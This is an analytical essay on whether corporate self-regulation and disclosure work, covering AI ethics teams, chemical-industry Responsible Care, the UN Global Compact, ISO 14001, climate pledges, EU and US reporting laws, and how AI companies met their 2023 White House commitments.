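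*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, a scientist who had been asked to reduce the problems in a major product was told that it would ship in three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ethics staff generally had more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because fixing them, unlike measuring them, could delay the launch.

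Ethics staff had more influence where the company required an ethics review before release, alongside its privacy and security reviews. Named people had to approve each stage, and the product team had to make essential changes before launch. Elsewhere, ethics staff did best when they could present a concern as a legal risk or a product flaw. Other concerns rarely got priority.

The 25 interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) also suggest that product managers held most of the power. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Yet some product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) assumed that other teams were making sure AI was used responsibly. Where both patterns occur together, the managers who could stop a product assume that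 others are checking it, while staff who worry about it lack that power.

Ethics teams are also easy to cut. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some after the interview. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work. Twitter cut most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft dissolved its ethics and society team in 2023, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI and its published principles. Microsoft's case is close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, because the company kept its public commitment after losing some of the staff who carried it out.

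Ethics staff may overstate how often companies ignore them, and many told Ahlawat and colleagues that they did not see how product teams reached their final decisions. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, researchers contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Some of the worst cases may therefore be missing.

### What a public text is good for

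The best argument for published principles is that they give staff and outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Google employees had no AI principles to appeal to in the 2018 protest that supporters often cite, because Google published them only after employees had signed petitions and resigned. The protest shows that staff can change a company's conduct when the company needs them. The principles then made it easier to notice when Google changed course, because reporters could compare the old and new pages within a day. An unpublished policy could have changed without anyone outside knowing.

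Staff have protested again since Google signed the Pentagon contract. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that a director had resigned over Google's military work. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned, saying she had lost confidence that Google was true to its stated values. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left the same month, said Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI and to have no veto over it. Google let the disputed contract lapse in 2018, but there is no sign that it will give up this one.

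Staff can raise objections like these only if they are free to speak. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. In November Breese reported that her challenge had helped to force a reversal on gagging former staff. This could make it easier to check whether Google follows its principles, because former employees are among the few people who know which projects its reviewers turned down.

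## Voluntary environmental programmes and climate targets

Since 1987 larger US factories have had to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects the figures in a public database, the Toxic Release Inventory. Google, by contrast, can turn down a project without anyone outside the company knowing. Factories must report whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members over many years. The factories supply the figures themselves and sometimes make mistakes, but the figures measure pollution rather than company policies.

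### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful firm could do little on its own to protect its reputation. In October 1989 the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to take part.

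Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, and the safe use of products by customers. They specified procedures but set no limits on emissions. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox pointed out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

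Each firm graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider checked it, and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law is part of the reason for the weak enforcement, because it limits the penalties that rival companies may agree to impose on one another.

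### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

The firms that joined polluted more than expected for their size and sector. They also tended to be larger and better known, and to work in more polluting parts of the industry. This selection effect was the opposite of the one in Germany's CDR Initiative, which invited companies it already considered advanced. A heavily polluting firm has more to gain from a respectable programme, especially one that costs little to join.

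Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. When King and Lenox compared individual plants instead of firms, the gap was smaller, with increases of about 13 points for non-members and six for members, but members still lagged.

The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is weaker than the evidence that it failed to speed it up. In a separate test, King and Lenox found no statistically significant change in firms that joined or left after 1990, partly because few firms switched. They also suggested that the programme might have helped by drawing attention to non-members. If so, it caused some of the non-members' improvement, and comparing the two groups understates its effect.

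Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection problem more directly, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences that would make a company more likely to join but would not directly change pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey persuaded the whole company to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana would become a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If many such plants pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is the likely cause.

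The study found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than three years of reductions.

The exact figure depends on the method. An earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with fewer plants, mostly found no significant effect on pollution per employee. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, and some variants of the model estimated an increase of 7–9%. The method also assumes that a technique developed at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to cut pollution at the company's other plants, a strong assumption for companies that joined a programme for sharing good practice. Still, neither version found that membership reduced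 pollution by a worthwhile amount.

A firm might pollute more after joining because membership relieves some of the pressure on it. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, since after an accident or a lawsuit a member can show that it was following accepted practice. They also note that the industry was protecting its reputation. A trade association can do that by changing what the public believes, whether or not pollution falls.

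### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care did better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. Pairing members' plants with similar non-members' plants gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The true size is uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme, and both cover the period before outside auditors were involved.

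A company's own interests may explain the difference. An explosion kills its workers and stops its production, while most of the harm from extra air pollution falls on the neighbours. Members therefore had more reason to use what they learned from one another about safety than what they learned about emissions. Swiss companies similarly adopted cybersecurity strategies much more readily than principles for AI.

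### What outside certification added

The association announced an overhaul of Responsible Care in 2002 and made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Auditors visited each member's head office and some of its plants. Because certification covered every member, researchers could study how audits affected firms that had not volunteered for them.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. The result held under several assumptions about why firms joined. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants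 over the same period.

Certification may still have had some effect despite these results. Firms knew from 2002 that audits were coming, so some may have improved before 2005, and a small effect could be hidden by yearly swings in emissions. But auditors certified only that a firm had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and a firm with an excellent system could set itself undemanding goals.

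BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year* reports the association's announcement that its members had achieved record employee safety for a third year in a row. Without the injury rates of comparable firms outside the programme, the announcement can't show what Responsible Care contributed.

### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, launched in July 2000, deliberately does not audit its members. Companies commit to principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. The chief executive signs a letter of support, and the company then publishes a yearly progress report, which the Compact does not verify. The Compact removes members only for failing to report, and until 2009 a new member could go four years without reporting before being removed.

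John Ruggie, who did much to design the UN Global Compact, called its core a "learning forum". Georg Kell, its director, said the Compact kept the barrier to entry low so that companies with serious problems could join and improve. The German CDR Initiative's development partnership rests on the same idea, which makes sense if companies behave badly mainly because they don't know better.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, studied the UN Global Compact using data on 2,950 listed American firms from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which were members. They relied on a research firm's ratings, which gave each company points for "strengths" and "concerns". Strengths included recycling, pollution-prevention programmes and human rights policies. Concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and recent controversies over labour conditions at suppliers.

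Berliner and Prakash treated the strengths in these ratings as cheap to acquire and the concerns as expensive to fix. Earlier research supports this, having found that environmental concerns were associated with actual pollution and breaches of the law, while environmental strengths were not.

After joining, members gained about 1.1 more strengths and about 0.5 more concerns than non-members did over the same period. Most firms had no concerns on the measures used, so half a point is a large difference. Both effects shrank but did not disappear when Berliner and Prakash compared members only with firms of similar size, profits and sector. In one version of the analysis, the gain in strengths was no longer significant and the rise in concerns was marginally significant.

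They concluded that members took the cheap steps and benefited from the association with the UN, but did not address the costly problems. With only 42 members in the sample, it is safer to say that the Compact did not reduce serious problems than that it increased them. Members already had more concerns than other firms before they joined, and a company may join because it expects trouble.

Berliner and Prakash also checked whether rating analysts looked harder at members, and found signs of closer scrutiny for strengths but not for concerns. However, members may be more open about their problems. Thrall (2021) found that they were significantly more likely to respond publicly when campaigners accused them of human rights abuses. This change in disclosure may be useful to their accusers, but it doesn't establish that the companies stopped any abuse.

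### ISO 14001 and the firms that accept audits

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, dates from 1996. To meet it, a facility must review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, it leaves the level of emissions to the firm. Firms may declare their own compliance, but certification requires an outside audit.

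Potoski and Prakash reported in their study of legal compliance that setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility in the standard's early years. The audit can also uncover legal violations, which regulators may then punish. Certification is therefore more expensive for firms that break the law, as it must be to serve as an informative signal.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, examined more than 3,000 facilities that the EPA regulated as major sources of air pollution. The certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others. The difference remained after Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance, and for the possibility that its performance had influenced its decision to join.

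Other research on ISO 14001 has found mixed results. Berliner and Prakash's review cites one study that found lower emissions at certified facilities, another that found no effect on environmental performance, and a British one that found certified sites complied with regulations no better than others. In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, Potoski and Prakash (2014) found that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's own regulation is. A good result in the United States may therefore not hold elsewhere.

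The usual objection to the favourable studies is that firms willing to accept an audit were better to begin with. Controlling for past emissions partly addresses this, but it can't rule out that something else, such as a change of management, led a plant both to seek the certificate and to clean up.

Responsible Care is a useful check because its members did not choose to be audited. If audits of management systems cut pollution by themselves, emissions at members' plants should have fallen relative to those at other plants once certification became compulsory. Vidovic and colleagues found no such fall, which considerably strengthens the objection.

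Comparing ISO 14001 with Responsible Care doesn't settle the matter, because the two schemes rewarded audits differently. A factory that earns an ISO 14001 certificate can show it to customers who ask for one, as Ford did of its suppliers. A Responsible Care member that passed its audit only kept the membership it already had. Some members may also have held ISO 14001 certificates already, so their managers would have learned little from the new audits.

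There is stronger evidence that audits affect which firms join. Without audits, Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms, much as TRUSTe's undemanding privacy seal attracted untrustworthy websites.

### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Corporate climate targets are more specific than any of these codes. They specify an amount and a date, so anyone with a company's emissions data can tell whether the company met its target.

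*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020. About 60% met their targets and 9% missed them. The other 31% stopped mentioning the target without disclosing the outcome, so the failure rate is between 9% and 40%. Some of the silent companies may have merged with another company or replaced the target with a tougher one, but a company that had met its target would usually have wanted to announce it.

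Only three of the firms that missed their targets received press coverage for it. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, the tone of news coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. By contrast, companies had received more favourable coverage and better environmental ratings when the targets were new.

Companies thus received the reward when they made the promise and faced almost no consequences if they broke it. Numerical targets let anyone check whether a company had failed, but nobody was responsible for checking. Laws increasingly require large companies to disclose their emissions, which should make checking easier.

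The 60% that succeeded are also weaker evidence than they seem. Companies can choose easy targets. The pandemic cut travel and production in 2020, and the world's energy-related carbon emissions fell by about 5% that year. Electricity was getting cleaner in many countries anyway. To find out what the targets achieved, researchers would have to compare these firms with similar ones that never set a target.

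### Leaving net-zero pledges

Net-zero pledges, in which a company promises to cut its emissions to almost nothing and offset the rest, usually have a 2050 deadline. They are easy to make because most of the executives who sign them will have retired by then. Some companies have already withdrawn their pledges.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the UN convened in 2021, asked banks to align their lending with net-zero emissions. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, after Republican politicians accused financial climate alliances of breaking competition law. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to relax the requirement to align their lending with a warming limit of 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway, and the alliance closed in October. A parallel alliance of asset managers had already suspended its work in January, days after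 BlackRock left.

The banking alliance lost members even after it loosened its rules, so strict rules were probably not the main reason banks left. Membership had become politically risky in the United States, and a bank could leave without a penalty. Several of the banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets, so leaving doesn't necessarily mean lending more to polluters. But outsiders can no longer judge these banks against a common set of rules.

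Oil companies have cut back firmer commitments. BP said in 2020 that it would produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. It reduced the planned cut to 25% in 2023, then dropped it in February 2025 and planned to increase production. Like Google with its list of excluded uses, BP abandoned its commitment when keeping it looked too costly.

### Audits, targets and expulsion

The table compares the programmes on the features that most often come up in proposals for better ones.

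| | Who checks | Grounds for removal | Numerical target | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The member | Persistent breaches, never used by 2000 | None | Pollution no lower, or higher; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors, on management systems | Persistent breaches or no certificate | None | No discernible further change |
| UN Global Compact | Nobody | Failure to report | None | More policies, and more serious problems |
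| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors, on management systems | Failed audit | Set by the firm | Lower emissions in the US; mixed results overall |
| 2020 climate targets | Usually nobody | None | Set by the firm | About 60% met, with no comparison group |

Outside audits are associated with better results in ISO 14001 but not in Responsible Care, so they don't seem to be enough on their own. What the auditors examine probably matters too. None of these programmes required auditors to confirm that pollution had fallen by a stated amount.

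In the early 1990s, the EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. There were no audits, but anyone could follow a company's progress in the Toxics Release Inventory. Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that participants cut their emissions more than other firms did. Vidovic and Khanna later attributed little of the decline to the programme. Even with a clear target and public data, researchers can disagree about how much firms would have cut without the programme.

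Expulsion is the hardest feature to judge because programmes have rarely used it to punish bad conduct. The Global Compact has removed many companies for failing to report, but it does not remove a member for submitting a poor report on time. The threat of removal gives companies a reason to write something, which improves disclosure at most.

King later drew wider lessons from this research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. They also need clear, impartial evaluation, and the more successful ones often use outside checkers.

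The American nuclear industry had all of these. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Twice it gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet", because plant operators knew it could act where the institute could not.

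Conditions in the nuclear industry were unusually favourable because there were few companies and regulation limited competition between them, so a firm that spent money on safety did not lose customers to a rival. The institute's effect is also harder to measure than that of Responsible Care, because nearly all the operators joined at about the same time, leaving no comparable group of non-members.

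## Sustainability reporting required by law

Banks could leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance when membership became awkward, but large companies cannot opt out of laws that require them to publish sustainability reports. Most of these laws do not regulate conduct, so a company can comply by reporting its pollution without reducing it.

Reporting laws allow a fairer test than voluntary programmes do. They cover firms mostly according to size, which largely removes the bias that arises when firms choose whether to take part. A good control group is hard to find, though, because similar firms in the same country usually have to report too. Researchers therefore tend to use firms abroad, where energy prices and politics may differ.

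### A directive with few rules on content

The EU passed its Non-Financial Reporting Directive in 2014, and companies had to apply it from the 2017 financial year. It covered listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, or about 11,000 firms (Collevecchio, 2025, *How Companies Are Responding to the CSRD*). Each had to describe its policies, results and risks relating to the environment, employees and social matters, human rights, and corruption.

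The directive did not require a particular reporting standard, specific figures or an outside check. Under "comply or explain", a company could also leave out a topic if it gave its reasons. A firm could therefore satisfy the directive by writing that it had an energy policy, without publishing how much energy it used. National governments enforced the directive.

### More activity, measured mostly through ratings

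Even this undemanding law seems to have prompted companies to do more. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that firms the law covered increased their social and environmental activities, starting before it took effect. A firm that will soon have to describe its human rights policy has a reason to write one early. The increase came mainly from firms that had previously done and reported little, as one would expect if the law caused it. Germany's CDR Initiative, by contrast, mostly attracted companies that had already done the work.

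Fiechter and colleagues ran tests to rule out a general European trend. They also looked at new initiatives, internal arrangements and performance, and judged the change to be more than greenwashing. Cuomo, Gaia and colleagues (2022) studied EU companies outside finance from 2008 to 2018 in *The effects of the EU non-financial reporting directive on corporate social responsibility*, and also found gains in transparency and performance.

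The weakness is in how researchers measured performance. Ernst points out in *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* that studies of the directive have mostly relied on reporting practices or outside ratings. Agencies often base ESG ratings on what companies publish, so a law that makes companies publish more can raise their ratings even if nothing else changes. Research on the UN Global Compact and on corporate climate targets also suggests that ratings can be a poor guide to conduct.

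*Does a widespread CSR reporting mandate provide sustained real effects?* (Baradulinaitė, 2023), a master's thesis with data to 2021, found that the mandate had a lasting effect on disclosure, but its results for CSR activities were inconclusive.

### Emissions under the 2014 directive

Ernst measured greenhouse gas and waste in tonnes and water in cubic metres, rather than using ratings. The study compared European companies with American ones that operated only in the United States, from 2010 to 2021. Ernst estimated that the directive cut European companies' emissions by 14–22%, depending on the method. The 14% seems to be a mistake, because it matches the estimate for direct emissions alone. The corresponding estimate for total emissions implies about 17%.

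That is a surprisingly large effect for a law that required no figures, and there is reason to doubt it. S&P Global, which supplied the data, estimated the emissions of companies that did not publish them. Ernst adjusted for this, but the figures for those companies are still estimates.

Ernst also found a fall of about 19% among American companies with a subsidiary in the EU, and took this as evidence that the directive had effects beyond Europe. But the directive would have placed few new duties on most of these companies. It is at least as plausible that big international firms were cutting emissions faster than purely domestic American ones anyway. If so, the European estimate is too high as well.

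The effect also varied by industry. Ernst found significant falls in total emissions at financial and healthcare companies, mostly in their supply chains, where emissions are hardest to measure. In energy, materials and utilities, which emit the most, the estimated falls were 8–14%, but these estimates were too uncertain to be evidence that emissions fell.

### Britain makes companies publish a total

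Carbon disclosure laws are narrower and stricter because they require companies to report a figure. Since autumn 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) first estimated that the requirement cut emissions by 14–18% and raised production costs by 9%. In the version published a year later, they estimated a cut of about 8%, and the rise in costs was no longer statistically significant.

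The estimate is rough, since it halved between drafts, but the data were unusually good. Large factories in the EU had to report their emissions under its carbon trading system, and accredited verifiers checked the figures in the same way before and after 2013. The sample was small, with 24 British companies and about 100 from other EU countries. British companies' emissions dropped as soon as the law applied and stayed lower for about two years, after which the two groups' emissions converged.

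Each factory's emissions were already listed in a public register. The new law only required the owner to add them up and publish the total in its annual report. More than two-thirds of the British companies had also been giving emissions data voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects it. The 8% is therefore mostly the additional effect of compulsory disclosure beyond voluntary disclosure.

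### American factories compare themselves with their rivals

The American programme made new information public. From 2010 the EPA required more than 6,200 facilities, responsible for about half of US emissions, to measure and report their greenhouse gases. It published the first figures in January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these facilities with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing since 2004, and found that American emissions fell by 7.9% after publication.

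The facilities certify their own figures. The EPA runs automatic checks and could impose penalties of up to $37,500 a day, but at the time of the study it had never taken enforcement action under the programme. Some of the fall in reported emissions could therefore reflect more favourable reporting. Tomar found that firms also increased their capital spending, which suggests they paid for real improvements.

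Most of Tomar's evidence points to benchmarking, in which firms use their rivals' figures to judge their own. A plant manager who learns that a competitor makes the same product with a third less gas knows that a cut is possible and may be able to work out how. After publication, the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20–31%. A plant's standing among its peers predicted its later cuts only when Tomar calculated it from figures that were public at the time. If inefficient plants had been catching up anyway, more recent unpublished figures should have predicted the cuts too. Firms that often looked up rivals' financial filings also made larger cuts.

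Fear of legislation also seems to have mattered. The effect was larger in states whose senators favoured climate action, and at facilities tied to their member of Congress through campaign contributions. This fits Maxwell and colleagues' argument that firms improve to prevent legislation.

Tomar (2023) found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. That may be because the EPA published figures plant by plant on a government website, and few investors would add them up. Tomar accepted that a rule aimed at investors could cut emissions in another way. There is some support for this from American mining, where a 2010 law made listed companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that safety violations and injuries then fell at those companies' mines.

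Plants began measuring their emissions in 2010, but Tomar found no significant response until the EPA published the figures. This result is less certain than the main one because Tomar had to estimate emissions for 2008 and 2009. If it is right, a company that tracks its own conduct and tells only its regulator has less reason to improve than one whose figures are published.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the programme for most industries. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, reports that the oil and gas industry has tried to weaken the methane rules but keep the wider system, which it relies on.

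### Companies that stayed silent or moved their emissions

Companies don't always file the reports the law requires. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) examines a French law that requires companies with more than 500 employees to file carbon reports. Only half of these companies filed at least one report between 2014 and 2021. Nearly all of those that did covered emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but only some included their suppliers.

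When a reporting law leaves out suppliers, a company can lower its reported emissions by buying what it used to make. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (2024) examines this under the British law, which covers a company's own operations and the energy it buys but not its other purchases. It finds that reported emissions fell while estimated supply-chain emissions rose. The size of the shift is uncertain because the supply-chain figures are estimates, but some of the 8% reduction may be emissions that moved to other companies.

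Mandatory reporting also costs companies money. In the mining study, labour productivity fell along with injuries. Chen, Hung and Wang found in 2018 that a Chinese reporting rule reduced both pollution in cities with many affected firms and those firms' profits. These losses are partly a result of reducing injuries and pollution. They also help to explain why companies lobby against reporting laws, as they did with some success in Brussels.

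### The second EU directive and its first reports

In 2022 the EU replaced the 2014 directive with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which was due to cover nearly 50,000 companies. It ended "comply or explain", introduced detailed common standards and required an outside check. Companies must also assess "double materiality", which means reporting on a topic if it matters to their finances or if their effect on people or the environment is significant.

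Companies already subject to the old directive published the first reports in 2025. Collevecchio read those of ten large Italian and French firms and found that they decided what mattered in very different ways. Most scored each topic from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, but some reported anything with a combined score of 2 while others required as much as 8. One company would therefore report a risk of data misuse with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, while another would omit it. The number of impacts, risks and opportunities ranged from 26 to more than 100 per company. The firms reported little about workers in the supply chain or local communities.

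These were first attempts, and comparability might have improved with practice, but the EU cut the directive back before most companies had reported.

### The cut-back of 2025 and 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to the EU's sustainability reporting rules in February 2025, and the final law took effect on 18 March 2026. According to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026), an EU company now must report only if it has both more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to change their national laws.

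*Omnibus I is finalised* (2026), a page by the consultancy Nexio Projects, estimates that about 80% of the companies previously in scope no longer have to report. The Commission gave the same figure in 2025 for its milder proposal, so the real share is probably higher. Even an 80% cut would leave about 10,000 companies, fewer than the 2014 directive covered. Large companies that were not under the 2014 directive will publish their first compulsory reports in 2028.

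The rules on content also became lighter. Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published* (2026) explains that outside checks remain but will stay at "limited assurance", in which an auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest the report is wrong. The EU had planned to move to the fuller check that auditors carry out on financial accounts. It also dropped the planned standards for individual industries. Ernst had argued for targeted rules in the industries where the 2014 directive showed no significant effect, such as energy and utilities.

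Companies also gained wider rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (2026). EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Commission had adopted simpler reporting standards and a voluntary standard for smaller firms.

The change has created a possible control group, because many companies prepared to report and then fell outside the scope, while others just above the thresholds still have to report. Comparing companies just above and below €450 million in turnover would be a better test than comparing European companies with American ones, if researchers can still find emissions data for the smaller companies.

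### Stricter rules for labels

The EU relaxed its reporting rules but tightened its rules on sustainability labels. Since 27 September 2026, EU consumer law has banned these labels unless a public authority created them or they are based on a certification scheme. The scheme must be open to any firm that meets its terms and must provide for withdrawing the label from firms that break them. An independent third party must check compliance, so companies can no longer award labels to themselves.

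The rule addresses several of the weaknesses that made TRUSTe's privacy seal attractive to bad websites, though it does not set how demanding a scheme's requirements must be. It covers labels about environmental or social characteristics, and it is unclear whether a data protection label counts as social. If it does, Switzerland's Digital Trust Label could fail the requirement that the checker be independent of both the scheme's owner and the applicant, because SGS now owns the label's criteria and sells the audits.

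### What companies reported about AI

None of the EU's sustainability reporting standards is specifically about AI. The closest one, on consumers, covers privacy and discrimination, so a company has to discuss its algorithms only if it judges their effects to be material.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (2026) examines the reports of 20 large companies for the 2024 financial year and records whether each company disclosed a given risk. The sample consists of one telecoms, one financial, one pharmaceutical and one retail company from each of Slovenia, Germany, Italy, France and Spain.

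| Risk disclosed | Companies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 13 |
| Data governance and privacy | 9 |
| AI as a risk in its own right | 2 |

One financial company described how its board oversees AI and how it assesses AI risks. Several others mentioned AI only as a source of innovation. The sample is too small to give reliable rates for Europe, and a yes-or-no record doesn't show whether an account was thorough or a single sentence. But the order is the same as in the Swiss and French disclosures, and making reporting mandatory does not seem to have changed it, at least in the first year.

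### Counting tonnes and counting bias

The best evidence that compulsory disclosure changes conduct comes from countable quantities, such as tonnes of gas or injuries. Where a law required descriptions, researchers found more policies and higher ratings, but much less evidence of better results. The British study comes closest to comparing voluntary and required disclosure directly, and it suggests that the legal duty added a modest improvement that soon faded. It doesn't rule out an effect from voluntary disclosure, because those companies may already have made some cuts when they began to report voluntarily.

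Other pressures also affected the factories. The British and European ones already paid for their emissions under the carbon trading system, and the American ones faced a possible climate law. A reporting duty without such pressures might have less effect.

Firms have no agreed way to measure most digital conduct. If two banks each publish the gap in loan approvals between men and women, but only one adjusts for income, neither can tell how it compares with the other. A regulator could set the method, as the EPA does for boiler emissions, and firms might then start benchmarking. Some digital measures are already close to standardized, including the electricity a data centre uses and the share of hate speech notices that a platform reviews within 24 hours. Even these can mislead, since a platform may review a notice quickly but decide it wrongly.

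It is harder to measure whether an ethics review stopped a harmful product. A law requiring companies to describe their reviews would probably produce more descriptions, and California's disclosure law for AI developers has the same measurement problem.

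## AI companies' safety promises to governments

In July 2023, no American law required AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities or to tell anyone the results, so the Biden White House asked the leading companies to promise to do both. Seven signed that month, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Companies made more promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and again at the White House in September 2026.

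### The 2023 commitments and their scope

The 16 companies made eight promises and said they intended to keep them until laws on the same subjects took effect. The White House set no deadlines and created no way to monitor what the companies did.

The July version covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company's promise did not apply to a new model slightly weaker than a rival's. In September the White House closed this gap by changing the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

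### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. They then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. They ignored leaks and press reports, so a company's score depended only on what it had chosen to publish. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

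The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four points), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Publish models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
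| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% |

The top score, for marking content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models had nothing to mark and were given the full score. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still the best result.

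The lowest score, for securing model weights, matters more because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In the paper's text, eleven companies scored zero, including Palantir, but the detailed scores show full marks for Palantir. Counting those marks would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

### Scoring one indicator

The companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse of their products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team in its documents and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

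Only Google and Inflection passed; OpenAI, which ranked first overall, did not. Google's and Inflection's documents described safety assessments before a product launch and teams that could use a full range of tools to block malicious users. Adobe had written about its AI ethics engineering team, but Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that the team had any power. Anthropic's statement that safety work was a company goal also did not qualify.

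The test is sensible, because ethics staff at technology companies have often lacked the authority to delay a launch. But a document can remain in place after the practice it describes has ended. Inflection got its point even though most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

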